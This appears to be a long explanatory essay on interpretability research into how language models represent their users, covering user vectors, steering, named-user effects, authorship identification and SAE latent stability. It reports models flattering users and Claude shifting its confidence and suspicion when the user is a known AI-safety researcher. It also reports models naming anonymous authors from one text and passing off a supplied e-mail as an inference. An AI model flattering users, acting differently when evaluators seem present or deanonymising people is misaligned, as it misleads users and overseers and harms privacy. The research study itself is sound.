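When the decoder read every layer, the original model's behaviour usually changed to match the new attribute, though more gradually than the decoder's answers. When the decoder read only a middle layer, its answers changed just as readily but the model's behaviour changed far less, even though both versions had been about equally good at reading. The adjustments had changed the middle-layer decoder's answers without changing much that the model used.

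Training data made a similar difference. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general questions read SelfDescribe almost perfectly, but gave worse control than one trained on SynthSys. High reading accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a decoder has found the representation that matters for control.

In another test, the researchers traced which neurons in the 8B model led it to treat users as French, Indian or South Korean. They selected 14 neurons for French, 26 for Indian and 8 for South Korean, and raised their activations to various strengths while the model read a description of a different user. As the strength increased, the model became more likely to write the new country in the infobox, and the decoder's answers shifted the same way. The description stayed the same, so the decoder can't have been relying on its words alone. This is the strongest evidence in the study,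 although a neuron that contributes to the answer "France" may represent France in general rather than the user's nationality.

A follow-up paper from the same group, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), proposes training interpretability assistants end to end instead of using hand-designed agents to form and test hypotheses about activations.

### Compressing a user into 128 numbers

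In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a much simpler decoder and train it for reading and control at the same time. Five of their 13 attributes are demographic: gender, continent, education, political orientation and income. The others include the user's trust in AI, intent, emotional state, interaction style and preferred kind of evidence. For each conversation c and attribute a, they ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it assigns to each option. They call the resulting list of probabilities, b_a(c), the model's belief.

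They then run two copies of the model, a teacher that reads the conversation and a student that sees only a question about the user. The names are a little misleading, because neither copy learns anything and both keep their original weights. Training changes only two matrices that connect them. The read map, A, compresses the teacher's activations at the last token of the conversation, h_T, into a short user vector:

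v = A h_T.

In these models h_T has 4,096 numbers and v has 128. The write map, B, turns v back into a vector of full length, which the researchers add to the student's activations at the same layer:

h̃_S = h_S + B v.

The student then answers the question. If b̂_a(c) is its list of probabilities, training adjusts A and B to minimise the average of

D(b_a ‖ b̂_a) = Σ b_a log(b_a / b̂_a),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. Suppose that, after reading Joan Tarrant's messages about her roof, the model gives a probability of 0.8 that her education ended with school and 0.2 that she went to university. A student with no information might give 0.5 to each. The formula then comes to 0.8 × log(1.6) + 0.2 × log(0.4), or about 0.19, and it would be zero if the student's answers matched. Since the student never sees Joan's messages, everything it knows about her has to pass through the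 128 numbers.

Holmov and colleagues trained these maps for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B on about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 were real exchanges between people and chatbots. The other 31,000 were adversarial prompts, which the team added because ordinary users rarely seem hostile or deceptive.

Compression reduced accuracy only slightly. In Llama, a probe on the user vector gave the model's preferred answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a probe on the full activations. However, the model's preferred answer was somewhat unstable. When the researchers reworded a question and rearranged its options, on average only 72 to 78 per cent of the versions agreed with the most common answer. For an attribute with two options, even random answers would score at least 50 per cent on this measure.

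### Changing the user vector

To change an attribute, such as gender from male to female, the researchers subtract the average user vector for one category from the average for the other. They scale the difference Δv to length 1 and replace the activations h with

h + αBΔv,

where α sets the strength. In Llama, this changed the model's multiple-choice answer to the target category 78 per cent of the time. Steering with the same kind of difference in the raw activations did so 21 per cent of the time, and random vectors 13 per cent. The advantage was smaller in the other models:

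| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The write map B itself contributed to this. Holmov and colleagues kept the user vector but replaced B with a random matrix of the same shape. The trained B did better than the random matrix for 85 of 86 pairs of categories in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

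But B had been trained to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, which the test also used, and the raw activations had no such training. The figure of 78 per cent therefore measures how well the researchers can control the model's answers about its user, not how strongly the same numbers affect ordinary advice. The paper gives examples in which steering changes a story's protagonist or a film recommendation, but these are individual cases. Holmov and colleagues also found that the intent a model infers in its user affects whether it refuses a request.

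When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama, the model's answers about the other twelve also changed 37 per cent of the time on average. An edit meant to make the model treat Joan as wealthier might also change its answers about her education and the continent she lives on. Some of this may reflect what the model has learned about people, since income and education tend to go together. Even so, the vector does not let researchers adjust each attribute independently. The directions for intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and interaction style are nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means that two directions are identical.

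### Stated cues and natural conversations

Many earlier probes were trained on text in which users said who they were. Holmov and colleagues tested whether such probes also work when users don't say this. They added sentences such as "I don't have much money" before ordinary requests, trained probes on the resulting activations, and scored them with a measure that gives rare and common categories equal weight. In Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing gives about 0.34. The results for Qwen and OLMo were similar. Probes trained on natural conversations transferred much better, scoring 0.70 on other natural conversations and 0.72 on the requests with added sentences in Llama.

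The comparison isn't quite even, because probes are scored against what the user said for stated cues but against the model's own multiple-choice guess for natural conversations. An unsteady guess could therefore lower a probe's score. That can't explain the whole drop, because the other probes were scored against the same guesses and still reached 0.70.

This result weakens some of the findings about stereotypes, because Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on introductions. Their probes for Llama and Gemma also tended to classify users as children after neutral conversations, although nobody had mentioned age. Some of the apparent change in the user model may have come from using a probe on conversations unlike its training data. I would put more weight on the answers to indirect questions, which don't depend on probes. Not every probe fails this way, since the gender probe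 of Chen and colleagues transferred from role-play to Reddit comments.

### A default user, in three models

The user vectors for different conversations were surprisingly alike, with an average cosine similarity to the overall mean of between 0.89 and 0.92. At a similarity of 0.9, the mean direction accounts for 81% of a vector's squared length, so only about a fifth of a typical vector distinguishes one user from another. The rest describes a default user, whom the probes classified as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though only the last with confidence. The replication of the Harvard dashboard also found a default that leaned male.

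Holmov and colleagues then removed this default and compared how the three models arranged what was left. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models position the same conversations relative to one another. The three pairs of models scored between 0.73 and 0.79, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations.

They also tested whether one model could use another's vectors. They found the rotation that best aligned the two models' average vectors for categories such as "low income", then used it to rotate the first model's vectors for conversations where the two models gave different answers. Given a rotated vector, the second model's probe gave the first model's answer 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation.

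All three pairs of maps learned from the same conversations and the same 13 questions, so some similarity was likely. The models share an arrangement of kinds of user, with wealthier users in one direction and hostile users in another. A similar arrangement would be useful for comparing models, but it would exist even if no model could distinguish between two similar users.

### Assumptions about what a user wants

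A model's assumptions about what a user wants may affect its answers more than the demographic attributes it infers. When someone asks "Did I do something wrong?", for example, the model may assume that they want an honest assessment or that they want reassurance. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to put such assumptions into words. For requests for personal advice and posts about personal conflicts, the most common two-word phrase in the stated assumptions was "seeking validation".

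In a more structured version, the models scored each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted information or was in the right. The researchers trained probes to predict these scores from the activations of two Llama models. For the 70B model, the probes explained 64 per cent of the variation in the scores on average, and 91 per cent for emotional support.

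Steering towards the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support generally made the answers more flattering, and steering towards a wish for information or practical help made them less so. Objectivity was an exception, because steering towards it made answers more evasive. Steering directly against sycophancy also worked, but it lowered a general score of answer quality by more than half at worst, compared with about a tenth for steering the assumptions.

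In many of these experiments, the scores came from GPT-4o or Gemini, while the activations came from Llama. A probe that predicts how another model scores a user must rely at least partly on information that any competent reader could find in the text. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that each assumption has a unique internal state, and that their directions may capture linguistic features that accompany the assumption.

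They also offer an explanation for the flattery. When messages written to hint at a wish for validation were addressed to another person, 94 per cent of people's judgments were that the writer wanted reassurance or emotional support. When people imagined sending the same message to an AI system, only 58 per cent expected that kind of support. Models trained on conversations between people may have learned that people who write such messages usually want support, and applied this to users who expect it less often from an AI system.

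An assumption about what a user wants depends more on the message than on the person. Joan wants practical help when she asks for a letter to her landlord, but she may want reassurance an hour later when she asks whether she was rude to him on the phone. A good assistant should change its assumption between the two requests, so the assumption can't be used to keep track of Joan.

### How many people share one profile

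Each attribute describes a type of person, but a combination of enough attributes might describe only one. The five demographic attributes of Holmov and colleagues have 3, 6, 2, 5 and 3 possible values, which gives

3 × 6 × 2 × 5 × 3 = 540

profiles. The other eight have 2, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 6 and 4 values, so they multiply this by 5,184, for a total of 2,799,360. If four of the attributes really amount to one distinction between two kinds of user, the total is 233,280. For an invented chat service with 100 million users, spread evenly over the profiles, the numbers would be as follows:

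| Attributes | Possible profiles | Users per profile |
|---|---|---|
| The Harvard team's four | 72 | about 1,390,000 |
| Five demographic attributes | 540 | about 185,000 |
| All 13, with the four similar ones merged | 233,280 | about 430 |
| All 13 | 2,799,360 | about 36 |

An even spread is the most favourable case, but real users are far from evenly spread. In 94 per cent of the conversations, for example, Llama guessed that the user had been to university. If each of the 13 attributes had one value that 60 per cent of users shared, and the attributes were independent, the most common profile would fit 0.6^13 of users, or about 0.13 per cent. That is roughly 131,000 people out of 100 million. Someone with unusual values for several attributes would share a profile with far fewer people.

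More specific facts would quickly reduce the number of people who fit the description. Very few people are fifty-eight, repair bicycles in Hull and have a leaking roof, and if the model already knows a user's name, the name alone might be enough to identify them. A chat model can use all of these facts while they are in the conversation. The experiments don't show that it combines them into anything like a single record of Joan, and the 13 attributes don't cover most of them.

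Even a profile that fits only one person may stop fitting them, because emotional state, interaction style and apparent intent can change within a conversation. If Joan became angry about the roof, her new profile might match another user's better than her own earlier one. In *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, an informal experiment with Llama-3.2 3B, the encoded age also changed when a different user took over. It changed at once if the text announced the new user, and within one or two turns if it did not. This is useful in an assistant, but it means that the representation describes whoever seems to have written the latest messages.

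The 128 numbers of a user vector can take far more combinations of values than the 13 attributes can, so almost any two conversations will produce different vectors. None of these studies tested whether those differences come from the people or from the conversations. One could collect several conversations on unrelated topics from each of a thousand users, and check whether vectors from the same user are closer together than vectors from different users with the same demographic profile. If they weren't, the vector from Joan's letter about the roof could be used to distinguish that letter from others, but not to distinguish Joan from other people with her profile.

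## When the user is a named person the model already knows

A model's only information about Joan Tarrant comes from the conversation. If Barack Obama gave his name in a chat, the model would also have stored facts about him, perhaps reached through an entity cell. It might still represent Obama and the user separately, answering questions about Obama correctly while treating him like any other user.

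Experiments on this question involve three identities that don't always match. The told identity comes from account details or the user's own introduction. The inferred identity is the model's guess based on what the user writes and how they write it. The true identity is that of the person at the keyboard, which the model can access only through the other two. If an aide used Obama's account to polish a speech, the told identity would be Obama, the inferred one might be a speechwriter, and the true one would be the aide.

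### Telling Claude who is typing

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, adds a logged-in user's account e-mail address to the text the model reads. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *User awareness in frontier models*, used this feature to test whether Claude behaves differently with people it knows about. For each identity, they supplied an e-mail address, a working folder named after the person, and a memory file with the person's name and employer or job. In a separate version, they supplied only the e-mail address.

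They compared four groups of 70 identities:

- famous people in AI, many of them safety researchers;
- unknown people in AI, who had invented names but the same employers as the famous ones;
- famous people outside AI, such as actors, musicians and athletes;
- ordinary people from a synthetic collection of American biographies.

Kyle Joffrion appeared twice, among the ordinary people as a student with a Gmail address and among the unknown AI people with an address at MIRI, an AI safety organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, also had a MIRI address. Comparing the two Joffrions shows the effect of the employer, and comparing the MIRI Joffrion with Yudkowsky shows the effect of the name.

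The researchers first asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what it knew about the user. Given a name and background, it recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous users, though it sometimes added that the user might only share the famous person's name. A model can therefore apply stored facts to the person typing, at least when asked.

The main experiment used tasks in which the user's identity should make no difference. In one, Claude chose between two actions in an ethical dilemma and said how confident it was that it would act that way. One dilemma was whether to give a food voucher to a starving person who was not on the approved list. In the other tasks, Claude estimated its chance of solving a difficult exam question, graded an answer out of ten, or responded to a request that sounded harmful but might not be. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading and Sonnet 5 did the rest. The researchers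 used the same 100 or so items for every identity and measured how far each identity's average was from the average for ordinary people.

When the user was a famous person in AI, Claude's confidence in its own choices was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower. Claude also more often reasoned before answering, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 points on the borderline requests. It refused about as often as before. Unknown people with the same employers produced smaller shifts in the same direction, so the employer explains part of the effect. Fame in general explains little of it. When the researchers repeated the dilemmas with reasoning switched off, famous people outside AI changed Claude's confidence by only 0.24 points, in the opposite direction.

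### Which people made a difference

Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points, nearly eight times the standard deviation among ordinary users. The share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points, and the share of borderline requests it treated with suspicion fell by 7.3 points. With the linguist Emily Bender, suspicion rose by 14 points. When Zhong and colleagues ranked all 280 identities by the overall size of the shifts, famous safety researchers took eight of the top ten places, though there were only 23 of them.

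Suspicion is a noisy measure. Sampling alone gives an ordinary user's average a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so about three of 280 identities should be off by 7 points or more by chance. Askell's figure is less noisy because it averages two versions of her e-mail address, but I still put more weight on the fall in confidence. Claude was suspicious 11 points less often with an address she had published, and 3.3 points less often with one the researchers had constructed from her name and employer. If the difference is real, the model responds partly to a familiar string of characters and not only to the person it refers to.

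The researchers then compared Askell with invented users on 24 models from six families. Confidence was lower with Askell than with ordinary Gmail users in 22 of the models, and significantly so in 16. When they ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, safety researchers again took eight of the top ten places, but Yudkowsky came first and Askell only 45th. Second was Angel Diaz, an invented person with an address at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. A model can evidently react strongly to a user's employer even if it has never read about the user, so a large shift alone doesn't prove that it has recognised an individual.

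In the main experiment, the researchers checked 14,066 trials involving the identities with the most pronounced effects. Claude's reasoning referred to who the user was in only 118 of them (0.84 per cent), though for Sonnet the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning. Some other models mentioned the user far more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63 per cent of its reasoning about the Askell trials and the matched controls.

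With reasoning switched off, the fall in confidence for famous people in AI was still 80 to 83 per cent as large as with reasoning on. When the researchers instead told Claude that an unknown user tested AI systems for misaligned behaviour, the fall without reasoning was only 45 per cent as large. Claude seems to respond to a stated job partly by thinking about it, whereas a recognised name has most of its effect without any written reasoning.

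This evidence is entirely behavioural. The researchers changed the text that the models read and measured the models' responses, so the results don't reveal any internal mechanism. Askell's name might activate something like an entity cell. It might instead activate the whole subject of testing AI models, with no distinct representation of her as the user. To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the rest of the prompt the same but name her as the author of a file and make someone else the user. If Claude's confidence fell just as far, the presence of her name would matter more than whether she was the user.

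### Characters and users with the same name

Models also associate characteristics with names that don't identify a particular person. In informal tests in 2026, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote stories about characters when the prompt gave only their names. A character called José earned about $42,000 a year, while one called Wei earned about $111,000. But when users called José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for each of them.

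Likewise, the models adapted their advice when a user wrote "I am a woman", but not when the only clue to the user's gender was a woman's name at the end of the message. So a model can apply a stereotype about people called José to a character without applying it to a user.

The models may not have inferred the users' incomes, so the tester also tried conversations with stronger clues. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and another mentioned double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same question about salary. Gemini recommended about $147,500 to the first and $145,000 to the second. When asked afterwards what the users already earned, it guessed between $800,000 and $1 million for the first and about $85,000 for the second. The later question may have prompted the guess, but the clues were already in the conversation when Gemini gave its advice, and they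 had almost no effect on it.

Requests for recommendations gave different results. When asked for a book, the model was more likely to suggest romance to a user who wrote with emojis and a friendly greeting, and science fiction to a blunter user. The tester suggests that post-training, the later stage that teaches a model how to treat users, has limited stereotyping where it would look like discrimination but not where it looks like personalisation. This explanation fits the examples, although emojis could suggest light reading whatever the user's gender.

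These tests don't contradict the results for Askell. An address at Anthropic with Askell's full name points to a single person, but millions of people are called José, and nothing in the prompt identified one of them. A test with only a handful of budgets could also easily miss a small effect. Zhong and colleagues averaged about 100 items per identity to find shifts of one or two points.

### The user as a role

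A chat model might represent "the user" as a role that applies to whoever is sending the messages, just as "the president" applies to whoever holds the office. If Joan hands the keyboard to a neighbour, the neighbour becomes the user. *Language Models Model Us* (2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 could infer people's traits from their dating-profile essays, and the model identified the writer's gender 86 per cent of the time. The study treated users like any other authors, but it suggested that chat training probably teaches a model a special role for the current user, and that models may make inferences about users that they don't make about other writers.

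Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, found a direction that separates text written as a user from text written as an assistant. Companies test chatbots on simulated users, but a language model playing a user tends to remain polite, thorough and cooperative, like an assistant. To study this, the researchers took 720 real conversations and had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one twice, from the user's point of view and from the assistant's. If h(d, user) and h(d, assistant) are a layer's activations at the first token of the two reflections on conversation d, the direction is

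v = average over d of [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)].

Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic should mostly cancel out. At layer 11, adding a vector along v that was 0.3 times as long as the activation raised the model's score for writing like a user from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. Steering by the same amount in the opposite direction lowered the score to about 1. When asked for help with flat-pack furniture, the model wrote a short, plain request if steered along v and a detailed plan of work if steered the opposite way.

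The researchers then gave the simulator profiles of individual students, describing how each one wrote or approached a maths problem. Steering the simulator to write more like a user in general made it write less like the student in the profile. For each profile feature, a judging model ranked conversations produced at four steering strengths, including no steering, by how clearly they expressed the feature. For features of writing style, the unsteered conversation came first 34.7 per cent of the time and the most strongly steered one came last 38.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

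One would expect this from a direction that averages over hundreds of users and so keeps mainly what they have in common. It represents the role and contains nothing that could distinguish Joan from her neighbour. But Qwen was imitating users in this experiment, and Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses the same direction for the person it is talking to when it acts as an assistant.

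### Naming an author from a single text

Models can sometimes identify an unnamed user. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She had turned off memory, and a friend who entered her text on his own computer got the same answer.

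Claude couldn't identify friends of Piper's who had published little, but it sometimes named other members of their circle. Apparently it had picked up the group's style or interests but couldn't tell its members apart. The reasons it gave were often nonsense. It justified one correct guess by claiming that effective altruists, whose movement Piper has written about, famously love a film she had reviewed.

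Reports like this are hard to weigh because people whom the model fails to name have little reason to publish. *claude knows who you are* (2026), by a much less prominent author, reports that Opus 4.7 named him from two paragraphs at least about 90 per cent of the time on one day and about 15 per cent the next. The model named some readers who tried the test on their own writing, but not others. It recognised the Finnish blogger Kaj Sotala, but another Finnish writer in the same community told him that Claude kept attributing that writer's texts to Sotala.

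Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, provided the missing success rates. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time. It also gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments. The rate was 69 per cent for people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2 per cent for those who hadn't posted there.

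The researchers also gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate how well it knew that person, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the author of none of the reviews by people it rated 0, and of 76 per cent of those by people it rated 3. When the researchers ran the Reddit test five times, the model was right every time for 93 per cent of comments by the most familiar users. Joan has published nothing, so a model could not name her from her letter.

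Subject matter explains some of this success. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords for each of 34 new papers on language processing and asked which researchers work on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12 per cent of cases. This rose to 53 per cent with the title and abstract, and to 76 per cent with the full text and a direct question about who wrote it. Rewriting texts to disguise their style also reduced Opus 5.5's accuracy, from about 41 to 15 per cent on a smaller set of private reviews but only from 35 to 31 per cent on papers. A model thus recognises authors by a mixture of their interests, knowledge and writing habits, in proportions that depend on the kind of text.

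Another test measured whether a model that recognises someone's writing can also imitate it. Given only the username and forum, Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit accounts, then tried to name the author of each imitation. Among the accounts it rated as familiar, it could identify 166 from their real comments, and it attributed at least one imitation to the right account for 74 of these. It did so for only 9 of the 219 familiar accounts it couldn't identify from real comments.

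In contrast to the reversal curse, the ability to name a person from their writing correlated here with the ability to imitate their writing from their name. Both tasks may draw on the same stored representation of the person, or Reddit users with distinctive habits may be easier both to recognise and to imitate. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not convince a human reader.

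Most of these tests asked directly who had written a text, so they don't show that a model works out the user's identity in ordinary conversation. However, Sotala reported that Opus 4.7 mentioned him by name when he had asked only about the writer's native language. A model that recognises a user's style might treat that user differently, as Claude did with Askell, but the two large studies don't test this, because Zhong and colleagues told the models who the user was and Desai and colleagues asked them to guess.

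### Shared accounts and false names

The experiments with named users also show how a model responds to a false name, because an automated program, not the famous person named, sent every request. Naming Askell in the account details was enough to change Claude's behaviour. The table compares this case with Piper's tests and with an invented case in which Joan's daughter uses her mother's account.

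| Case | Told identity | Inferred identity | True user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper enters her own draft, with memory off | None | Piper | Piper |
| A friend enters Piper's draft | None | Piper | The friend |
| A program sends requests with Askell's details | Askell | Not measured | No person |
| Joan's daughter uses Joan's account | Joan | Perhaps someone younger | The daughter |

When a friend of Piper's entered Piper's draft into a chat, Claude correctly identified Piper as the author, but the user was the friend. The author and the user also differ when someone pastes in a letter or article that someone else wrote. An assistant that assumed its user wrote the latest text would often be wrong.

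A model can also present an identity it was given as one it inferred. In an early run, Desai and colleagues noticed that Claude Code quoted the account holder's e-mail address when it attributed a text to that person. The answer was correct, but the address would have been there whoever had written the text. The team then ran nearly all their tests through a route that left out account details. A reader of The Argument similarly found that most of Claude's wrong guesses were writers listed in the reader's saved preferences.

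A shared account keeps the same address when a different person uses it. If Joan's daughter logs in as her mother to ask about a university course, the model receives Joan's address together with messages that suggest a younger user. Its activations might reflect the change, as they did in the small Llama model, where the encoded age changed when a new user took over. But the model would also have to distinguish a second user from Joan asking on someone else's behalf. Saved notes could make this harder. Claude Code's memory files accumulate facts about "the user", so if both women talked about themselves, one file could attribute the daughter's university application to Joan, a fifty-eight-year-old bicycle repairer.

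Researchers could measure whether the user's stated identity or the writer's identity has more influence by making the two conflict. They could submit Piper's unpublished drafts from an account in Askell's name, and then from one in Piper's own. If using Askell's account lowered Claude's confidence equally for her writing and Piper's, the stated identity would be causing the drop. Repeating the test on an open-weight model would also let researchers check whether the activations at the user's messages represent the account holder, the writer or both.

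## How stable these representations are across models, training and conversation

Most experiments on how networks represent people examine a single trained model at a single moment. The neuron, latent or direction they identify may be absent from a retrained network, and its meaning may change during a conversation. Some results are encouraging, such as the Trump neuron that Goh and colleagues found in all four CLIP models they examined. But the most careful tests of stability used latents for features such as punctuation and first letters, or directions for truthfulness and sentiment, so applying their results to representations of Obama or Joan Tarrant involves some guesswork.

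### Training the same autoencoder twice

An SAE starts from random numbers, which training then adjusts. If a language model contained one fixed set of concepts, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same latents whatever their starting numbers. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random starting numbers.

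Latents have no fixed order, so number 500 in one SAE may correspond to number 20,000 in the other. The researchers used an algorithm that gives every latent in one SAE its own partner in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this twice, once with the vectors that determine when latents are active and once with the directions used for reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

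By this standard, the two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their latents. For a larger SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent assigned to it in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. An SAE could likewise contain a clear latent for Obama that is missing from another SAE trained on the same model.

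The overlap depends partly on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with more latents and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalise total activation overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input. *Position* (2025), a paper on why researchers should prioritise consistency, reports a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. That score is an average correlation between matched latents, so it isn't directly comparable with a share of 30 or 42 per cent.

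Training SAEs on more data also makes their latents more consistent. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a close match in the reference rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Yet even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another SAE would contain the same latents.

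*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers an explanation for much of this instability. Its experiment used artificial data built from 100 known concepts. Eighty had independent directions, and the other twenty lay in the same plane. Retrained SAEs recovered the eighty almost every time, but a latent for one of the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no natural pair of axes, so each SAE could divide it differently while still describing roughly the same plane.

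If the directions for recent American presidents lay in a small shared region, one SAE might have a latent for Obama while another had latents for Democratic presidents and for the years after 2008. Researchers could then reliably find the region, but only sometimes a latent for Obama.

### When one latent becomes several

A larger dictionary can replace one latent with several narrower ones, as happened with San Francisco in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude. Whether any of the narrower latents is "the same" as the original depends on whether researchers compare the latents' directions, the inputs on which they are active, or their effects on the model's output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) draw these distinctions in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* and prove that two latents can have identical directions but never be active together, or perpendicular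 directions but always be active together.

To compare when two latents are active, they use

ρ = E[h h′] / √(E[h²] E[h′²]),

where h and h′ are the latents' activations and E is the average over inputs. Suppose that a small SAE has one latent for Obama. A larger SAE has one for his presidency and another for the rest of his life, which are never active together but otherwise copy the original's direction and strength. If the presidency accounts for 64 per cent of the original latent's average squared activation, its ρ with the original is √0.64, or 0.8, and the other latent's is √0.36, or 0.6. Comparing directions would suggest that all three latents are the same, although neither of the new ones covers everything about Obama.

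Researchers who find both parts can use them together. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious problem, in which a general latent stops responding to some of the cases its label should cover. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 seemed to respond to words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Latent 1085 was active instead.

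Latent 1085 responded to variants of the word "short", but its direction also contained a component for the letter S. That component was about a fifth as large as the one in latent 6510, but latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter. Ablating latent 1085 strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the S component from its direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. They call this absorption, because the narrower latent has taken over part of the function of the general one, latent 6510.

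Absorption happens because SAE training penalises latent activations. Suppose the direction for Obama, o, and the direction for his inauguration, g, both have length 1 and are at right angles. Any text about his inauguration is also about him, so the SAE has to reconstruct o + g. If it uses one latent for each direction, each with an activation of 1, the penalty is λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. If the inauguration latent instead has the direction o + g, that latent can reconstruct the vector by itself, and the penalty is only √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. The SAE gets this lower penalty only if the Obama latent is inactive whenever a text is about his inauguration.

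Chanin and colleagues produced this effect with four artificial features. The SAE found all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, it learned a general latent with a gap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the mathematical argument covers only a simple family of dictionaries, so it doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would have such gaps.

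Templeton and colleagues found that things mentioned more often are more likely to have a latent of their own. A latent meant to represent one person, such as one labelled "Barack Obama", might therefore fail to activate on text about the most famous events of that person's life, because those events are the most likely to have separate latents. Checking only the texts that activate the latent most strongly would not reveal these gaps.

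Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. They found more of it in SAEs that were larger or had fewer latents active at once. They tested only the first letters of words, so the rate for people is unknown. Even for letters, the rate is uncertain. Their measure counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent dominates. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that the main latent often remains weakly active, so the measure probably misses many cases. Chanin and colleagues also chose the measure's thresholds by inspecting examples, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that they did not estimate its false positive rate. *C²R* (2026) proposes an extra training penalty to reduce both splitting and absorption.

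Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, took a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 49,152 latents for GPT-2 and trained a second, much smaller SAE on the directions of those latents. The second SAE broke down the direction of the Albert Einstein latent into several components, including ones for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, and words that start with a capital E.

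These components resembled latents in small SAEs trained directly on the model's activations. A small SAE might therefore represent Einstein as a combination of general properties, while a large one gives him his own latent, even though the language model is the same. However, the SAE that produced the components explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions it was trained on, so the rest could contain whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

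### Directions over a long conversation

Retraining an SAE leaves the language model as it was. Within a conversation, the model's own activations change with every message. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction keeps its meaning as this happens. Working mainly with Gemma 3 27B, they trained a probe to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then added questions at different points in a conversation and calculated the margin

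M = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)],

where φ is the probe's score and the sum runs over the questions. The margin is positive when the direction separates the answers correctly and negative when it has reversed.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative within three turns, possibly because the probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples and retrained the probe to track the truth in both situations.

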